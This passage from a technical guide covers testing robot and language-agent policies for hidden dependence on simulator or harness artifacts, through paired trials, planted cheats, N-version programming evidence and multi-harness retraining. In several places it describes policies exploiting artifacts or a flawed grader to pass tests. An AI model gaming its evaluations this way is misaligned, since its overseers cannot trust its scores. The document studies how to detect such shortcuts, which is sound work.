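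*Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. That is a large number for robotics. Abuelsamen found that among papers on robot hands that state the number of trials behind each result, the most common number was ten.

### Paired trials

Pairing gives a narrower interval from the same number of trials. The tester uses the same starting positions or tasks in both implementations and compares the outcomes task by task. Suppose that in the invented case the policy succeeds only in M0 on 34 tasks and only in M1 on 4, while the reference succeeds only in M0 on 12 and only in M1 on 7. The transfer gaps are still 30 and 5, but if the two policies' changes are unrelated, the interval for the excess gap is about 11 to 39, roughly what 190 unpaired trials per cell would give.

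Pairing results by task makes a comparison more sensitive because it ignores tasks that are always easy or always hard. *LEAF* (2026), which tests language-model agents that control robots, compared two harnesses on the same 120 task instances. The first solved 108 and the second 101. Only the first solved eight of the instances, and only the second solved one. Two equally good harnesses would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared only the totals, the figure would be about 18%.

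Even 4% is probably too low, because the 120 instances are 40 tasks with three random variations each. If all eight wins came from three tasks, they would be much weaker evidence than eight unrelated wins. *LEAF* therefore treats each task's three results as a group when it compares models.

Pairing runs helps only to the extent that the task determines the outcome. When *LEAF* had a fresh agent retry the same failed instance, Claude Opus 5.5 got the same result in 54 of 60 pairs of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 52 of 72. In a chaotic contact task, two runs from the same start may have almost nothing in common. Exact pairing is also not always possible. *ChunkTrust* (2026), which tests a way of adjusting how long a robot policy acts before its next observation, kept exact pairs in only 62 of 100 combinations of task and setting because some scenes could not be built.

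### Scores near zero or 100%

A score cannot fall below zero, so a reference with a low score can drop by only a few points. If M1 halves every success rate, a policy that falls from 80 to 40 has a gap of 40 points, and a reference that falls from 20 to 10 has a gap of 10. The excess gap is 30 points, although the swap reduced both scores by the same proportion.

Scores near 100% can also mislead, because they don't show how much margin a policy has. Suppose two robots move every crate in M0, one with barely enough force and the other with force to spare. M1 uses heavier crates, still within the contract. The weaker robot falls to 70% and the stronger to 99%, so the excess gap is 29 points even though neither robot relied on an artifact. An easy M1 can also hide dependence, because a policy that has lost half its skill may still pass every test.

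Testers can avoid most of this by choosing tasks on which the policy and the reference get similar, mid-range scores in M0. If they cannot, they should compare the losses as percentages of the M0 scores as well as in points, as with harnesses.

### Moving the suspected artifact

An excess gap shows that something about the swap hurt the policy more than it hurt the reference. It does not identify the cause, because a new implementation changes many things at once. To confirm a cause, the tester changes only the suspected artifact, by restoring it in M1 or removing it from M0.

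The warehouse robot that pushes whichever crate heads the list shows what to expect:

| Implementation | Order of the list | Policy that takes the first crate | Policy that looks for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0, unchanged | Red first | 95 | 95 |
| M0, artifact removed | Random | 19 | 95 |
| M1, unchanged | Random | 19 | 95 |
| M1, artifact restored | Red first | 95 | 95 |
| M0, harmless edit | Red first, the other four shuffled | 95 | 95 |

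The first policy's success depends on the order of the list, whichever software produces it. The last row is a control for mistakes in the edit. It uses the same shuffling code but leaves the artifact in place, so a drop in success there would mean that the shuffling broke something or that the policy cannot cope with any change to the list.

Real results are usually less clear. If removing the artifact from M0 hurts the policy but restoring it in M1 does not help, M1 probably lacks something else the policy needs. If restoring it recovers half the loss, the tester has found one cause and should look for another. If restoring it raises the reference's score just as much, the artifact makes the task easier for policies in general. Wall sliding in Habitat partly had this effect, since turning it off also hurt policies trained without it.

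Restoring a quirk is often easier than removing it. A tester may not be able to edit the commercial harness in which a model trained, but can make a new harness accept the old tool names or present the old message format. Restoring a quirk is also less likely to do accidental damage. An edit that breaks the simulator will lower the score, which looks like confirmation that the policy depends on the quirk, but a broken simulator is unlikely to bring a failing policy's score back to 95.

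### When no drop appears

A small excess gap with a wide interval is not a pass, because the result is still compatible with a serious loss. Suppose the policy falls from 80 to 76 and the reference from 60 to 59, again with 100 trials per cell. The excess gap is 3 points, but the interval runs from about −15 to 21. To rule out a loss of 10 points or more at these success rates, the tester would need about 650 unpaired trials per cell.

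Even a precise result cannot reveal an artifact that both implementations share. They can share one because they use the same code, or because a rewrite kept the original's assumptions. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes the main MuJoCo-based solver in the Newton engine as a full re-implementation of MuJoCo's algorithms, and Isaac Lab's *MJWarp Solver* calls it the primary, validated solver for Newton in Isaac Lab. A policy moved from MuJoCo to Newton may therefore be tested on new code that approximates contact in the same way.

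A planted cheat, a script written to exploit the suspected artifact, shows whether a swap could have caught that artifact. In the warehouse, the tester writes a script that always pushes the first crate listed and runs it in M1. If the script still scores 95, M1 also lists the red crate first, so a real policy's pass there doesn't show whether the policy relies on that order.

### Programs that failed together

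Two implementations can share errors even if their authors share no code. The best-known evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. The method should help most if the programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

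Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a trusted program.

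Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

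The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one program checked only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programmers had followed no rigorous development process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programmers had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, and that the critics had counted identical faults without reporting how often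 programs failed together. The count of identical faults isn't enough because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, failures were also not independent.

Two simulators can favor the same behavior through different faults. One engine might give a dragging foot too little friction, and another might detect its contact with the floor too late. A policy that drags its feet could benefit from both errors, even though the two engines' bug lists would have nothing in common.

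In another reply, made in 1997, Les Hatton accepted that failures coincide but still defended voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini examine his argument in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote among three programs failed on average 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed about 650 times less often. Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues found that Knight and Leveson's data broadly fit this expectation but that NASA's data suggested the opposite.

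Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language-model agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. The specification required the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

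Shape of Code raises the possibility that a shared specification causes shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had done so, but Ron and colleagues traced some failures to its ambiguity about how to measure angles. A task contract carries the same risk, because two teams may make the same wrong guess about something it leaves out.

Testers who ask a language model to write M1 should use a different model from the one that wrote M0. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Varying the prompt made little difference. Programs were more likely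 to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, so people should check by hand the parts of M1 that handle them.

Implementations can share faults, so the chances that each test misses an artifact can't simply be multiplied. If each of two swaps would miss an artifact one time in ten, both would miss it one time in a hundred if their misses were independent. With shared faults, both could miss it close to one time in ten. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

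### Testing many variants

Running more variants raises the chance of finding a real dependence, but also the chance of a false alarm. A tester who runs 20 harmless variants and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results are independent.

Picking out the worst of many results also makes a policy look weaker than it is. If its true success rate is 70% in all 20 variants and each gets 100 trials, the lowest score will typically be around 61% by chance alone. A developer who wants a pass can instead report only the best result. In PolySim, policies trained in Isaac Gym did about twice as well in MuJoCo as in Genesis, so a report that mentioned only MuJoCo would have looked much better. Listing every variant tried and repeating the interesting ones on fresh trials addresses both problems.

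The Holm correction, which *LEAF* uses, limits false alarms across a set of comparisons. It uses each result's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were involved. If four variants have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the tester compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. The first two fall below their limits, but 0.03 is above 0.025, so only the first two variants count as failures.

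*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) bases its final decision about each policy on new scenarios that both the policy and a reference run, and widens the bounds to allow for the number of policies tested. With 25 policies and 3,000 scenarios, a policy whose outcomes never differed from the reference's could still be up to 0.23 percentage points worse.

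Testers should write their decision rules before they see results. The rules should fix the score, the number of trials, the treatment of crashed runs and the smallest excess gap that matters. If that threshold is 10 points, the policy fails, meaning the tester concludes that it depends on what was swapped, only when the whole interval for the excess gap lies above 10. It passes only when the whole interval lies below 10, and any other result is undecided. The invented case is undecided with 100 trials per cell, where the interval starts at 6, and a failure with 400, where it starts at 16.

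Rules for the second implementation matter as much. For example, Singh preregistered a requirement that the developers' own policy walk in the MuJoCo model.

Checking the results every few trials and stopping as soon as they look convincing can push the false-positive rate above the usual 5%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers tests that allow early stopping without raising the error rate, and reports that they need up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed sample size. The tests also distinguish between policies sooner when each trial is scored for partial progress instead of just success or failure.

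An average can hide losses on individual tasks or variants. *ChunkTrust* raised average success across 50 tasks by 6.8 points, although success fell on nine of them. If a policy loses nothing in 19 variants and 80 points in the twentieth, its average loss is only 4 points. But the contract requires the policy to work in every valid implementation, and a customer may have the twentieth. The report on a policy should give the worst variant's score alongside the average, and that score should come from a fresh set of trials.

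### Decision table

The rows run roughly in the order in which a tester should rule things out.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands give different outcomes within a few steps | Wiring error or unmatched setting | Fix it and repeat the whole comparison |
| A trusted solution fails in M1, or M1 breaks the contract with no policy running | M1 is probably faulty | Repair or replace M1 |
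| The interval for the excess gap covers both trivial and serious losses | Undecided | Run more trials, paired if possible |
| The policy and the reference lose about the same | M1 is probably harder | Try a reference with a different training history, in case both use the same artifact |
| The excess gap is large, and small unrelated changes in M0 hurt as much | General fragility | Measure how small a change does damage |
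| The excess gap is large, and unrelated changes do little | Artifact dependence is likely, cause unknown | Change one part of M0 at a time |
| Removing one artifact from M0 hurts, and restoring it in M1 helps, but the reference hardly changes | The policy depends on that artifact | Restore it in M1 and see whether any excess gap remains |
| Removing the artifact hurts, but restoring it in M1 does not help | The policy needs the artifact and something else that M1 lacks | Restore other differences together with it |
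| The average is good, but one variant is much worse | Possible severe failure | Repeat that variant on fresh trials |
| The excess gap is reliably small, but a planted cheat also passes in M1 | No evidence about that artifact | Find an implementation in which the cheat fails |
| The excess gap is reliably small, and the planted cheat fails in M1 | The policy probably does not need that artifact | Move on to the next artifact on the list |

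## Retesting after training on many implementations

When a policy turns out to depend on one implementation, developers usually retrain it on many implementations. Robot developers vary masses, friction and delays, or use several simulators at once, as in PolySim. Developers of language-model agents vary tool names, message formats or whole harnesses. A policy that needs one version then scores badly in the others, so training favors behavior that works in all of them.

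Behavior that works in every training version may still rely on an artifact that all the versions share. Suppose the airline agent trains with ten sets of tool names and a shuffled tool list, but the search tool always returns the cheapest flight first. An agent that books the first result does as well in all ten versions as one that compares prices, and it also passes a retest with an eleventh set of names. To catch it, the tester has to shuffle the search results, whose order never varied in training.

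A retest therefore needs kinds of change that training never used, as well as new examples of familiar kinds. In AgentRobustBench's training recipe, for instance, most of the improvement on one kind of change came from including that kind in training. A policy trained with a stricter grader needs the same kind of retest, since it may have learned to exploit a flaw in that grader.

### Neutral names and degraded twins

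Training on varied interfaces normally scores the agent in each interface separately. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) also penalize the agent for choosing different tools in two interfaces that offer the same ones. They call this method Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR).

The method first replaces all tool and argument names with neutral ones, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. The descriptions stay the same, and the agent has to read them to tell the tools apart. After training, an adapter translates between the original and neutral names, like the wrapper in a renaming test, so the agent still sees neutral names.

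A program then builds an altered copy of each tool list. It adds a *degraded twin* of every tool, a copy that either is described as worse, for example deprecated or slower, or lacks an input the task needs. It gives all the tools new, neutral names and shuffles their order. Since the program made these changes, it can match each tool in one list to its counterpart in the other.

The penalty compares the agent's choices under the two lists. Whenever the agent is about to call a tool or answer without one, the researchers read from the model how probable each choice is. Let q(a) be the probability of choice a under the first list and p(a) its probability under the altered one. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

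D(p, q) = Σ p(a) × log[p(a) / q(a)].

In words, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each choice, weight it by the probability under the altered list, and add up the results. The penalty is zero if the probabilities match. Here are two invented cases:

| Choice | First list | Altered list, case 1 | Altered list, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
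| Book a flight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Degraded twin of the search tool | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty | | 0.22 | 2.44 |

The twin is not in the first list, so its probability there is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers use one trillionth instead. A 10% chance of calling the twin therefore counts about eleven times as much as the larger shift between two real tools.

CIPR makes this comparison in two ways. One takes a response the agent has already written, changes only the tool names in it, and compares the choices at each step. The other lets the agent write four new responses under each list and compares the average choices, because an agent that sees degraded twins may need to reason about them. The quantity that training minimises is

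total loss = task loss + λ₁ × same-response penalty + λ₂ × new-response penalty,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The task loss is still necessary, because an agent that makes the same wrong choice under both lists pays no penalty.

### AgentLM with new names

Tajdini and colleagues tried the method on AgentLM-7B, one of the models whose scores collapsed when Gu and colleagues renamed the shopping tools. It scored 78.9 in WebShop with the original names, "search" and "click", but only 5.5 with "find" and "press". They then used the same-response penalty to train a copy to match the original model's behavior under neutral names. The copy scored 81.0 with neutral names and 76.0 with "find" and "press". The synonyms were a fair test because the added training had used only neutral names.

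The original model already scored 75.7 behind the same adapter, so retraining added only 5.3 points to reach 81.0. Hiding the names recovered most of the loss without any retraining. In Gu and colleagues' version of the test, symbols had cut the same model's score to 2.4, so the effect of meaningless names seems to depend heavily on how the test is set up. Retraining helped most clearly with synonyms, where the agent saw the new names directly.

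Both models scored zero when the names were swapped so that each suggested the other action. This test shows that the retrained agent still follows a name that contradicts the description, although a contract requiring truthful names would rule the test out. The researchers therefore keep the adapter in place after training.

### A small gain over varied training

For a larger test, the researchers trained two Qwen models with reinforcement learning on 3,920 tool-use examples. They tested the models on 2,501 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right tool with the right inputs. The altered tests used 13 kinds of change, such as typos, decoy tools, and a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool under an unfamiliar name.

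| Model | Training | Original accuracy | Average on altered tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 63.7 | 33.9 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | One interface | 73.3 | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Varied interfaces | 74.0 | 54.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CIPR | 74.9 | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 84.2 | 73.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | One interface | 84.8 | 76.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Varied interfaces | 84.8 | 79.7 | 5.1 |
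| Qwen3.5-4B | CIPR | 85.0 | 80.7 | 4.2 |

On the altered tests, CIPR beat single-interface training by 15.5 points for the smaller model. Showing the single-interface model neutral names accounts for 8.9 of those points, varied training for another 4.7 and the penalty for 1.9. For the larger model, the penalty added 1.0 point. Each result comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

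Some of the altered tests also resemble the training. The degraded twins include tools described as slower, and several tests offer a slower copy of the correct tool. For the smaller model, the penalty raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points on the tests about speed but 0.7 on those about cost. The larger model gained about 1.4 points on each group. In some of these tests, the request doesn't specify a cheap or fast tool, so calling the costlier one is a mistake only if the contract requires economy.

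Testers should not judge a retrained policy by its gap alone, because a policy with a smaller gap can still be less successful. On τ²-bench, which has longer tasks where an agent helps a simulated customer, the larger CIPR model had the smallest gap in both the airline and retail tasks. But it scored lower than the single-interface model in every condition. On the unaltered retail tasks, it scored 57.3 and the single-interface model scored 66.7.

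The penalty can also encourage agents to do nothing, because an agent that calls no tool under either list is perfectly consistent. In one set of 30,012 altered tests, the CIPR model made no call in 388 more cases than the single-interface model.

### One shortcut replaced by another

The order of the tools had a much larger effect than the penalty. Tajdini and colleagues trained versions of the smaller model with different changes to the tool list, then asked for the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools. All of these models saw neutral names in the test:

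| Changes to the tool list in training | Right tool listed first | Costlier or slower tool listed first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 32.4% |
| One near-duplicate tool added | 70.8% | 16.5% |
| Order shuffled | 36.3% | 59.9% |
| Twins added and order shuffled | 60.5% | 46.9% |

Neutral names had removed one shortcut, but with one near-duplicate added, training seemed to teach the model another, which was to favor the earlier tool. A tester who always listed the right tool first would have ranked this model highest of the four, although its average over both orders was the lowest. Shuffling alone reversed the preference, for unclear reasons. Even the full method left a difference of almost 14 points between the two orders.

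### Domain randomization and its costs

Robotics researchers usually vary training through *domain randomization*, which means drawing the simulator's physical settings at random. This helped Muratore and colleagues' policies work on real machines. But every draw still runs on the same physics engine, so a policy can keep relying on a bug that none of the settings affect.

Randomization can also lower performance. In the earlier example of slippery and rough floors, the careful policy scored 20 points less than a specialist did on its own floor. A developer who randomizes over floors the robot will never meet loses those 20 points without any benefit. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write that excessive randomization makes policies too cautious, and that teams now prefer *system identification*. This means measuring the robot's friction, inertia and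 delays, then tuning one simulator to match.

They argue that one problem with this alternative is *simulator lock-in*. A team that has spent months matching one simulator to its robot cannot easily repeat the work for another, so the simulator's limits restrict what the team can try. Lock-in also makes retesting harder, because a sound policy may fail in a second simulator that is poorly matched to the robot.

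A realistic simulator can also make learning harder, especially for large robots. A joint's motor needs enough stiffness, or force per unit of position error, to hold the robot up. The required stiffness is proportional to the robot's mass times its length, so it grows with the fourth power of the robot's size, while the motor's maximum torque grows only with the cube. A robot twice as large in every dimension needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque. Early in training, the policy tries random joint positions, and on a stiff, heavy robot these soon reach the motors' torque limit. Lowering the stiffness in simulation makes learning easier, but the simulator then no longer matches the robot.

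Morgenstein and colleagues first trained a walking policy for Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, in a simplified Isaac Lab simulation with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. During this training, a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a carefully matched MuJoCo simulation, rewarding it for following the predicted poses, and ran it on the robot without further training.

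The argument for realistic simulation remains strong, even by the case study's own account. The case study calls sim-to-real work necessary and says that matching a single simulator has worked well in practice. Its final policy also trained in a MuJoCo model that had taken extensive measurement to build. Because it reports no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained only in MuJoCo, it shows that training on many implementations is possible but not that it is better.

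A simulator without torque limits may also teach the policy movements that no motor can produce, and the policy then has to unlearn them in the second stage. Both simulators count as training implementations, because the policy learned its movements in one and its motor commands in the other, so an independent simulated test would need a third simulator.

### Agents trained in several harnesses

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists three things a model can come to depend on when trained in a single harness: the format for tool calls, the arrangement of the history, and prompts that tell it when to reflect and when to stop. The developers varied all three in training. But by default they evaluated the model in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so those scores do not show how well it performs in an unfamiliar one.

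*MiMo-V2.6* used four small harnesses in a training run and tested the model during the run in Codex, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The model's average success rate on long coding tasks in those three rose from about 50% to 66%. This is good evidence that the skill carried over, but much of the rise may come from better coding in general. Comparing this run with equally long training in one harness would show how much the variety contributed.

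Bai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in either one harness or 18, then tested it in Claude Code. On one benchmark, training in one harness raised the model's score by 8.5 points and training in 18 raised it by 12.1, so most of the gain did not require a variety of harnesses.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found no clear transfer to a new harness. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded attempts from four harnesses, using two ways of comparing rewards. In a fifth harness, scores changed by −0.03 points with one method and +0.13 with the other. But the average gains in the four training harnesses were only 0.48 and 0.77 points, so the model had learned little that could transfer. The best and worst of those four harnesses differed by 7.1 points.

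A gain in an unfamiliar harness is easier to judge next to the gain from training in that same harness. *SKT* (2026) reports this as a proportion:

retained gain = (score after training elsewhere − score before) / (score after training in the test harness − score before).

In OpenCode, a model scored 5.80 before training, 11.60 after training in another harness called DeepAgents, and 15.79 after training in OpenCode. Training in DeepAgents therefore produced 58% of the gain from training in OpenCode (5.80 of 9.99 points). When the model was trained in OpenCode and tested in DeepAgents, the figure was 50%. About half of the gain from this training was therefore specific to the harness that supplied the examples.

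The retained gain can also be close to zero. *CoTrace* (2026), which develops a model and its harness together, moved a fine-tuned model to a baseline harness. The model solved an average of 18.3 of 89 tasks, compared with 18.7 before fine-tuning. The tasks were also of a new type, so the change of harness may not explain the whole loss.

Varying only the tool-call formats may help too. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as the developers trained the model on more formats, with the amount of data unchanged.

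### Practising an interface without learning the task

A low score in an unfamiliar harness can mean that the model never learned the task, or that it cannot operate the harness. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these explanations. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen models to imitate a larger model's successful runs, using either one harness or three, and tested them in another harness.

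Training by imitation in one harness could ruin performance in others. On function-calling tasks with several rounds, a model trained only with the standard tool-call format fell from 33.5% to 0.1% when it had to write its calls in JSON. Training in three harnesses avoided such collapses but did not always help in a fourth, unseen harness. Success there rose from 50.1% to 71.8% on tasks with medical records. On hard reasoning puzzles it fell from 17.6% to 9.8%, even though it rose in all three training harnesses.

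To find out what was missing, the researchers used *harness rehearsal*. They rewrote each training task so that the instructions spelled out every operation, leaving the model only to carry them out in the target harness. The model thus practised the controls without having to work out a solution. These are the success rates with the standard tool-call format:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6% |
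| Tasks in other formats | 8.5% |
| Rehearsal in the standard format | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |

Adding rehearsal raised the success rate from 8.5% to well above the untrained model's, so training had taught the model something useful that it could not apply in the standard format. Retraining on full tasks in the target harness may therefore be unnecessary, though a tester who saw only the 8.5% might not realize this. But rehearsal in the standard format alone cut success in JSON from 33.5% to zero, so a tester has to recheck the other harnesses afterward.

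Reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation, as in Lv and colleagues' comparison. When Lee and colleagues trained the original model by reinforcement learning in one harness for medical records, its success there rose from 36.1% to 59.8%, and it did no worse in the other three. Developers who train by imitation have more reason to retest their models in every harness they support.

### Splitting the implementations

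Machine-learning developers normally divide their data into examples for training, examples for choosing between finished models, and examples for a final test. They can divide implementations in the same way:

| Set | Airline agent | Four-legged robot | How often to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten sets of tool names, shuffled tools, two call formats | One engine with random friction, delays and sensor noise | Throughout training |
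| Selection | New tool names, reworded errors, another way of shortening the history | The same engine with another integrator and time step | Whenever developers compare saved policies |
| Final test | Shuffled search results, then a harness from another team | An engine with different contact code, then the physical robot | Once, on the chosen policy |

To make the split, a tester can follow these steps before training starts:

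1. Take the list of artifacts from the task contract and group them by kind, such as names, order, message format, timing and contact.
2. Reserve at least one whole kind for the final test. If training uses fifty sets of tool names, a fifty-first belongs in the selection set.
3. Put implementations that share code, such as Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, in the same set.
4. Write a planted cheat for each reserved artifact, and check that it succeeds in the training set and fails in the final test.
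5. Run a reference policy on the final test, and fix the number of trials and the passing score.

Bai and colleagues provide a useful example for agents. The 18 new combinations in their test are built from versions of each part that were used in training, so they suit a selection set. Claude Code has parts that were not used in training and was much harder for the agent, so it suits the final test set.

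Holding out implementations for testing need not weaken the policy, because what the training set covers matters more than its size. With the same amount of training, Bai and colleagues got better results from their 18 balanced combinations than from all 243, even though the 243 included the ones in the test. A random choice of 18 also did worse than the balanced one, scoring 47.9 on one benchmark compared with 52.8.

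When a policy is chosen because it scored best among many saved policies, that score will usually be too high because it is partly luck. The final test avoids this bias only if nobody has used it to choose anything. The model also should not have encountered the test in earlier training. A language model may have seen transcripts from a popular public harness, so a private one is safer.

Running more trials in the same implementation does not make up for testing in only a few. If testers could draw three implementations at random from all valid ones, and the policy passed in all three, it might still fail in up to 63% of the rest, at 95% confidence. If it passed in 18 out of 18, the limit would be 15%. Nobody can draw valid implementations at random, so testers should choose ones that break as many of the listed artifacts as possible.

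The results should include the policy's gap and its score in each final implementation, both before and after retraining. The repair has worked if the scores in the final implementations rise. If only the gap shrinks, the policy may just have become worse in the training implementations, as the τ²-bench results suggest can happen.

If the policy fails, developers may reasonably add the implementation it failed on to the training set, but they then need a new final test with another kind of change.
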